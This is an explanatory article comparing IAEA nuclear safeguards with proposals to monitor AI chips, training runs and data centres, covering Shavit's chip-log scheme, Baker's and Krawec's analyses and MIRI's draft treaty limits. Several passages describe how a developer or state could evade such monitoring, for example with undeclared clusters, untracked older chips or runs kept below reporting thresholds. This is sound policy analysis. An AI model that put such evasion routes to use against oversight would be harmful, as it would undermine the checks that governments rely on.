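# Monitoring AI Chips and AI Development as Nuclear Material Is Monitored

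## How nuclear material is monitored

Nuclear safeguards are measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Most of them are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty allows five of its members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to keep their nuclear weapons. All the others have promised not to acquire any, and they accept inspection of their civilian nuclear industry. In recent years several researchers have proposed monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, by tracking the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers for the most capable systems. The proposals borrow heavily from the nuclear system, and much of the argument over them concerns how that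 system works and what it once failed to detect.

### Why the material is the point of control

A nuclear bomb relies on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei, all in around a millionth of a second. Very few materials can sustain this reaction. Natural uranium can't sustain it in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down.

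One way to get material for a weapon is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched uranium (HEU); weapon designers usually want around 90%. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, typically by passing uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. The other way is to make plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. In a reactor, uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The spent fuel is dangerously radioactive, so a heavily shielded reprocessing plant has to dissolve it and extract the plutonium.

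Either way, the work takes large and peculiar installations. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need big, observable infrastructure, while the final assembly of a weapon can go on in small laboratories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes at it from the bomb-maker's side: getting the material is the hardest step, and design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. So inspectors concentrate on the material. (This may not last forever. Allison and Herzog worry that 3D-printed centrifuge parts and AI models with expert knowledge will shrink the footprint of a secret programme, though they think the detectors probably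 still have the advantage today.)

Civilian nuclear power complicates monitoring because it can also provide material for weapons. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can enrich it further, to weapons grade. Their spent fuel contains plutonium. The NPT guarantees its members the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, so safeguards allow states to hold the material but require them to account for it.

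The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. For each form of material, the agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process on dummy material and prepared the rest of the bomb.

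| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Conversion times set the pace of inspection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's earlier guidance, under which the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. Under that rule, the IAEA must detect the loss of separated plutonium or HEU within days or weeks, of plutonium in spent fuel within one to three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no secret material.

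### Declarations, accounts, seals and inspectors

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and provides the design of each plant, including its layout and the points where operators measure the flow of material. Inspectors check that a new plant matches its design and recheck it periodically. Each plant forms one or more accounting zones, called "material balance areas", and the operator keeps something like a bank ledger for each. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the itemised inventory that accompanies the ledger covers the type, quantity, location and physical form of all the material, along with any changes since the last report.

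Periodically, usually about once a year, the operator measures everything on hand and closes the books. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock expected from the ledger, and the closing stock is what the operator finds. For separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. For powders, liquids and gases, the result is almost never zero, because operators have to weigh and sample them and some of the material sticks to pipes.

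A reprocessing plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg and ship 7,900 kg. It should then have 600 kg at the end of the year. If the operator measures only 570 kg, 30 kg is missing, almost enough for four bombs by the IAEA's reckoning of 8 kg each. But the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% when a plant of this type closes its balance, and 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Because the 30 kg gap is well within that error, nobody can tell from the accounts alone whether someone stole the plutonium or the measurements were slightly off.

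The 80 kg is a standard deviation, and a gap is usually treated as significant only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, here 160 or 240 kg. If errors follow a normal distribution and someone steals exactly 8 kg, the chance of the gap exceeding 160 kg rises from about 2.3% to about 2.9%, which is too small an increase to be useful for detecting the theft. The thief would have to take 160 kg, or twenty significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 50%.

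Balancing the accounts more often helps. The same plant handles about 670 kg in a month, and a 1% measurement error on that amount is less than 7 kg. But an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read slightly high in June, and such errors add up over the year, whereas random errors would partly cancel. A thief can also take a little each month. Better accounting makes undetected theft harder but can't rule it out, at least in a plant this big, so the agency needs evidence that doesn't depend on weighing.

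Much of the evidence inspectors use comes from seals and cameras. After an inspector measures a container's contents, a seal shows whether anyone has opened it since. If nobody has, the contents don't need to be measured again. The simpler seals are wire or fibre-optic loops with a unique pattern on the body, which inspectors check on site or send back to headquarters. Electronic seals monitor the loop continuously and log every opening. Cameras record movements in stores and around reactors, and radiation detectors register spent fuel as it passes through a gate. Together, these tools preserve what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is broken or there is a gap in the footage, inspectors have to measure the material again, though neither proves theft, since people sometimes break seals by accident.

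Inspectors also have to catch operators who falsify their ledgers. The only way to do that is to open containers and compare the contents with the labels, and since there may be thousands of containers, inspectors check a random sample. The IAEA calculates the sample size with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity, and β is the highest chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors need to check 438 cans; for a 50% chance, 160; for a 20% chance, 55. The agency commonly uses these three detection levels. A thief could instead take 80 grams from each of a hundred cans. Inspectors would then need to check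 far fewer cans to pick one that had been tampered with, but they would need a much more precise measurement to notice the loss.

Under the standard agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. The agreement also allows some inspections without notice. Sometimes the IAEA inspects several plants in a country on the same day so that operators can't move material between plants and have it counted twice. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities for 2024.

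### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

All of these methods check what a state has declared, and Iraq showed how much a declaration can leave out. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running an extensive secret nuclear programme, with undeclared sites and foreign suppliers, that safeguards had largely missed. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

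The agency was already formally responsible for preventing this. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not, and allows "special inspections" at places not routinely inspected if the agency finds the state's information inadequate. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities, so a state could keep perfect records at those points while running a bomb programme elsewhere.

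Safeguards specialists have since distinguished between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the country has no other nuclear material. Accounting, seals and cameras are good at testing correctness. Completeness is much harder to test, because inspectors have to establish that there is no undeclared material anywhere in the country, with no records to start from.

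In 1992 the IAEA's board began to ask states for design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be nearly finished. In 1993 the agency started a programme to improve how it checks that states' declarations are complete, and in 1997 this led to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may sign. A state with a protocol in force reports on much more, including uranium mines and certain kinds of waste, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the declared facilities. Baker notes that the protocol also makes it politically easier to investigate a suspect site.

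Environmental sampling is probably the most striking of these tools. Handling nuclear material leaves dust, which a team of two collects by wiping surfaces with ultra-clean cotton cloths. To avoid contamination, one person touches only the cloth and the other handles everything else. Laboratories then pick out single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes. If a plant has declared only low enrichment, a particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation. Under the protocol, inspectors can take such samples at any location the agency specifies, but sampling the air, water or soil of a whole region to find an unknown site needs separate approval from the board.

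The agency needs leads to know where to take samples. Some are tips from national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies. Others come from public sources. Krawec describes an in-house database that gathers news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then review the entries by hand. Krawec says the system works because the agency compares the state's own reports, its inspection findings and this outside information, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all three.

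Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state from the evidence it has collected. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only for states with an Additional Protocol, and only if it has found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material anywhere else. It first did so in 1999. For 2024 the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements, of which 137 also had a protocol in force. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137, and for another 61 it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities. A statement by the EU (2026) to the agency's board still gives 75, with 63 evaluations under way. Nearly three decades after the protocol was introduced, the IAEA gives its strongest assurance for fewer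 than half of the states with comprehensive agreements. It describes that assurance as "credible" and says absolute assurance is impossible.

Baker finds no known major failure of the system in its strongest form, which combines comprehensive agreements with the protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but it rests on at most a handful of known attempts to cheat, and it would not include a programme that nobody ever discovered.

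Coverage also has a large gap in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects only what it selects from a list the state offers. Göttsche and Glaser conclude in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* that the present tools would not be enough to verify the stocks of countries with nuclear weapons, because these countries produced large quantities for decades with no outside monitoring. An inspector arriving now would have no trustworthy figure for the opening stock to put into the formula, and would have to reconstruct it from old records and physical traces. Specialists call this work nuclear archaeology, and it still needs development.

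### How an AI model is made

The AI systems at issue are mostly large models like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called model weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers produce the weights through a training run, the computation that creates a model or improves an existing one, rather than writing them by hand.

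Basic training starts with random weights. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the weights to make whatever worked more likely.

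Each adjustment consists of arithmetic operations, and a training run is measured by the total number of them, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion fragments of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes mainly from AI chips, high-end processors that do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is a widely used example, and analysts often express a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents. One H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. It would take about 7,000 years to train the model described above. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, wired together to exchange results constantly, would take under four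 weeks.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. In this example, the file is about one terabyte at two bytes per weight, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Running a finished model, called inference, uses much the same chips as training. It takes far less compute per fragment, around two FLOP per weight, but a service with many millions of users does a great deal of it.

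The compute required for a given level of ability also changes. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a later developer can match an earlier model with fewer operations. This is usually called algorithmic efficiency.

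## The case for monitoring AI chips in the same way

A developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Skill is hard to measure, and a government that respects civil liberties can't do much to control where researchers work. But compute comes from chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Supporters of monitoring want to track chips the way nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium, because developers can't do without them and can't easily hide them.

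*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case. It argues that frontier models depend on compute, and that compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiable and supplied by very few firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief that cites the earlier paper, gives the same five reasons.

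### Why chips

Developers' spending is good evidence that compute matters. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which comes to less than a hundredfold over the same period. The rest, a factor of several million, came mostly from bigger budgets and bigger clusters of chips. Developers kept paying because the returns were fairly predictable: a language model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. (The curve is a poor guide to particular skills, which can appear suddenly.)

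Tens of thousands of AI chips are much harder to hide than one. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. At the same rate, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example would draw nearly 130 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues describe data centres that cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a large power supply. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellites can spot most such buildings, but an owner could still put one underground or inside a factory. Most large data centres also hold ordinary servers, so a satellite image isn't enough to establish that a building holds AI chips.

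Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, which is impossible with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. A chip also has limited capacity, so what one customer is using is unavailable to the next. Governments already take advantage of these properties, as the United States does by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The UN's scientists observe that such controls also make compute contested, which could complicate any attempt to base a shared monitoring system on it.

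Chips are also easy to count, and each model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. An inspector can estimate from the count how much training an owner could have done. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. An owner who reports a much smaller total would have to explain why some of the chips were idle.

The strongest part of the case is probably that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia, an American firm, had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 cited by Sastry and colleagues. Its share of all AI chips is lower, because Google's own AI chips are of another type. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the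 world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

So a monitoring system could start its records at a handful of factories. Nuclear inspectors have no starting point as convenient because, as Baker points out, uranium sources and nuclear plants are comparatively spread out. But chip monitoring may not keep this advantage. Sastry and colleagues warn that refusing chips to Chinese buyers strengthens China's incentive to build its own supply chain.

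Governments mostly regulate cars and medicines as finished products, so supporters also have to explain why they should intervene earlier with AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that a finished model is much harder to find than a training run. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and a thief or an open release can spread copies widely. Some harms, such as those from the design for a new pathogen, would also spread far beyond the computer that ran the model. Nuclear weapons are fairly similar, since the final assembly of a bomb is also the hardest stage to detect.

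### A scheme for inspecting training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how the inspections might work. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme assumes that a developer will break the rules if it can still appear to comply, and that a government's hackers may help it.

Each AI chip would run protected built-in software that occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the weights, that doesn't disclose them. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages. Inspectors would then read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a transcript. To catch forgeries, the two sides would check that the training described in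 the transcript would have produced those weights. A fingerprint without a matching transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. A genuine transcript lets inspectors check the run against whatever rule the parties have agreed, such as a limit on compute, a ban on certain training data or a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills.

Under the IAEA's sampling formula, random inspections are better at detecting large training runs than small ones. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run used 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 230 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. If the run used only ten chips, they would have to check more than 20,000 for the same chance.

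The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips. A developer could show them 100,000 compliant chips and train the forbidden model on others elsewhere. Shavit therefore adds a third element, in which chip-producing countries track each chip from the factory onwards. In the IAEA's terms, inspectors use logs and transcripts to check whether a declaration is correct, and chip tracking to check whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four co-authors, starts from the same distinction.

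Shavit saw a possible bargain in this, similar to the one underlying the NPT. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 partly out of concern that China might use the chips to develop weapons or abuse human rights. If the two governments could agree on permitted uses and check that the chips were used only in those ways, the United States might be able to relax the restrictions.

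However, by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments may never trace. A developer could do a modest training run on those, or on ordinary chips, without leaving any log. The scheme also can't stop people from copying a model's weights. Shavit presents the scheme as a list of unsolved technical problems and says that solving them would be enough to make it work.

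In May 2023, two months after Shavit's paper, the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The proposal brought the comparison to a much wider audience because OpenAI makes ChatGPT, but it was a short statement of principle with no inspection procedure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) counts it among several policy proposals based on nuclear models and reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

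### What Baker takes from the nuclear record

Baker's 2023 study is the most detailed examination of whether verifying an AI treaty would be harder than what nuclear inspectors have already achieved. Baker judges verification systems by whether they detected serious violations, and examines many besides the IAEA's. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and were verified by satellites and on-site inspection. They led to one accusation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after one of the treaties took effect, the United States said that Russia had tested a missile banned under it. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

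The failures occurred under the IAEA's older, weaker type of agreement, which applied to Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria when they built secret facilities. Yet Baker finds no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of material from a plant safeguarded under such an agreement. The states that cheated avoided the inspected plants and built elsewhere. If AI developers behaved the same way, undeclared data centres would be a bigger worry than falsified records at declared ones.

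Detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea still built nuclear weapons despite the diplomacy that followed.

Baker considers the narrow task of enforcing rules on AI training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, with verification features built into the chips. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if a nuclear agreement worked despite one at least as bad. Baker considers secrecy manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and inspectors under the later New START treaty counted warheads under a soft cover that hid the design. Baker also considers cost manageable. The IAEA had roughly $150 million for verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would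 cost about as much as nuclear inspection or less.

States might also object that nobody has ever inspected data centres in this way and that no law provides for it. Baker replies that nuclear inspection once had the same problem. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and then extended its checks to all declared facilities in a state. Long afterwards, Iraq prompted the search for undeclared ones. At first, governments would have regarded an unannounced inspection as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Baker advises setting up a limited system for AI soon, with powers that can expand after a scare.

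Baker says the difficulty of monitoring AI chips would fall to a level already faced with nuclear material only if engineers first develop a private, secure and affordable way of checking chips, and if a limited monitoring system already exists when governments decide they want a strong one. I read Baker as showing that no single obstacle is unprecedented.

It doesn't establish that states would accept all of these burdens together, and how to check chips privately is still unsolved. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for checking how a computer has been used, and that governments will probably accept fewer burdens because they currently worry less about AI than they did about nuclear war. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an IAEA for AI would, like the original, depend on the consent of states and be unable to enforce anything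 by itself.

### Which of the inspectors' tools carry over

Krawec starts by listing 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each, both for chips and for the development of models. Krawec then considers how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it needs many countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

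Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, company statements and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents, safety tests and outside audits | Medium: depends on companies' willingness |
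| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at each data centre | Low: needs a body with the power to demand it |

The more important a tool is in nuclear safeguards, the lower its rating tends to be. The IAEA bases its accounts on the itemised list and uses open sources mainly as a cross-check. Krawec rates the list low because no authority exists to require it, although making an inventory of a data centre would not be very difficult technically.

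Seals, cameras, serial numbers and random sampling would also work on chips, since none of them depends on radioactivity. Radiation detectors and cotton swabs would be useless. Baker finds no obvious AI equivalent to environmental sampling, which is a serious loss, and the possible substitutes are cruder. Krawec suggests researching whether analysts could estimate a data centre's energy use from satellite images of its heat. The UN's scientists propose fitting the building with tamper-detecting power meters and devices that measure the traffic between chips. These could show that the chips are working hard, and perhaps that they are working together, but not what they are computing.

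Features built into the chips might work better. The experts the UN board consulted disagreed widely about whether such features could ever satisfy rival states. The optimists thought the features could reach production at scale with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it was impossible.

### Chips beside fissile material

Fissile material means the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

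| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How made | In enrichment plants, or in reactors and reprocessing plants, in a number of countries | By a few designers and, for about 90% of the most advanced, one manufacturer |
| How detected | By radiation, stray particles and the plants that produce it | Indirectly, by the size, power supply and cooling of data centres |
| How counted | By weighing and sampling, with errors that can exceed several bombs' worth at a big plant | One by one, so the accounts should balance exactly |
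| Whether used up | Gradually, in reactors; stored plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Training doesn't consume them, but they wear out or become outdated within years |
| Whether copied | No | Not without an advanced factory, although the models they produce copy easily |
| Whether replaceable | Hardly: a bomb-maker has few other materials to turn to | Partly, by older or ordinary chips and by better algorithms |

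In one respect, AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the machines that make the dangerous product, the file of model weights. Nuclear inspectors usually count the product, but there is a precedent for monitoring the machines. Baker recounts that under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA monitored the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges.

Counting chips gives only indirect evidence of what AI systems they were used to develop. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI capabilities have no equivalent of an isotope measurement, and an inspector would have to be as capable as the system to verify them. Supporters reply that this difficulty is why they want to count chips. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute a good rough guide to the risk from general-purpose frontier models, but a poor guide for specialised models,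 which can be dangerous with far less compute.

Chips become outdated quickly, which partly helps monitoring. Old plutonium stays usable, but Shavit expects untracked chips to matter less over time as newer ones outperform them. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, then after four or five years a hidden stock has only a quarter of the computing power the same money would buy new. To keep up, its owner has to acquire more chips, and each purchase risks detection.

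Better algorithms weaken the comparison with nuclear material, because they let the same chips train a more capable model each year. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but the danger from a given number of chips will change. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so monitoring can cover them even as older capabilities come to require less. They recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year.

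Businesses, hospitals and universities all use AI chips lawfully, so an inspector can't treat possession alone as suspicious. Supporters point out that reactors are lawful too, and that the chips they want to monitor are a tiny share of the total. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and around one in 400,000 of all chips. They would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing. They also estimate that renting enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million or more at the time, far beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. But they concede that someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming processors, and if that became practical, the exemption would become a loophole.

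## What the proposed agreements would require

Two groups have described in detail agreements that governments might sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, has drafted a fifteen-article agreement to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China let development continue slowly and under joint control. A framework from 2025 proposes a global "pause button" for computing power.

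MIRI and the AI Futures Project worry mainly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make ASI safe and that governments should prevent it until somebody does, which might take decades. MIRI states the premise more starkly in its *Summary* (2026), where it calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Anyone who thinks the danger is small will find MIRI's terms far out of proportion to it.

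MIRI has revised the text since its first draft. The earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave most of the checking to a strong central authority. The November 2025 agreement leaves it mainly to the United States and China, with a smaller body to coordinate them. In the annotations to the older draft, MIRI also advised against starting with smaller steps, but the newer text sketches a possible staged route that begins with joint declarations and shared information. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in conference proceedings, which keeps the same main limits and refers readers to the longer text for the articles.

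### MIRI's limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The 500-billion-weight model described earlier would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 90 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained on about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many have published weights that nobody can withdraw. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop developers from substantially improving old models.

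Scher and colleagues propose limiting the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would rather limit the model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, partly because training methods may improve before an agreement takes effect. The figures are provisional, and negotiators could change them.

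If a developer wants to do a training run in the middle band, its government must report the run before it starts and give inspectors an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing both the United States and China must be at the site in person and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, but they may not take any data away. During the run, they can ask for intermediate copies of the model, and the coordinating body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

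The coordinating body can grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. Some of this work could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The agreement treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to create superintelligence.

### Chip factories and data centres under MIRI's agreement

The training limits would have little effect if anyone could assemble a large cluster in secret, so the agreement would require registration of every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same jobs. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would have to be registered if they were in one building.

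Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their rated speed, in a low-precision format that doubles the speed. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore pass the reporting threshold undetected. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce and say it may have to be lowered to eight.

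Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find all the larger clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. A big data centre could stay where it is if inspectors could secure and monitor it, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Splitting a large cluster into unregistered pieces would be a violation.

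Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can use methods such as cameras, power and network measurements, features built into the chips, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the results match. They can also order slower connections between chips, because today's training methods need far more communication between chips than inference does. The owner must switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors can't establish. The rules allow less physical access at military and intelligence sites, which could make the agreement easier to sign but could also look unfair to everyone else.

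Monitoring at chip factories would run from fabrication of the processor and its fast memory through testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's governing council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock of chips and then withdraw. Member countries could normally buy chips from one another, but each sale of a chip-making machine would need the council's unanimous approval, because a machine could supply a defector with chips for many years.

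The restrictions on countries that stay out would extend well beyond AI chips. Members would need authorisation to sell these countries any other "advanced" chips, which the agreement defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the main processors in current phones and laptops, so a treaty about data centres could end up restricting non-members' access to electronics in general.

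Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a diplomatic problem because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to an existing workaround in nuclear monitoring, where Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### What laboratories would have to stop

MIRI's agreement would restrict AI research, whereas nuclear safeguards don't generally stop physicists from studying reactors. It would do so because a limit on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so its developer wouldn't have to report the run. Progress can also be sudden.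 The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
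- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division of the coordinating body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, and "banned" research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. At a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek, the teams that improve training methods would probably have to switch to other work, though the company could keep selling access to its existing models. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't also advance AI's general abilities.

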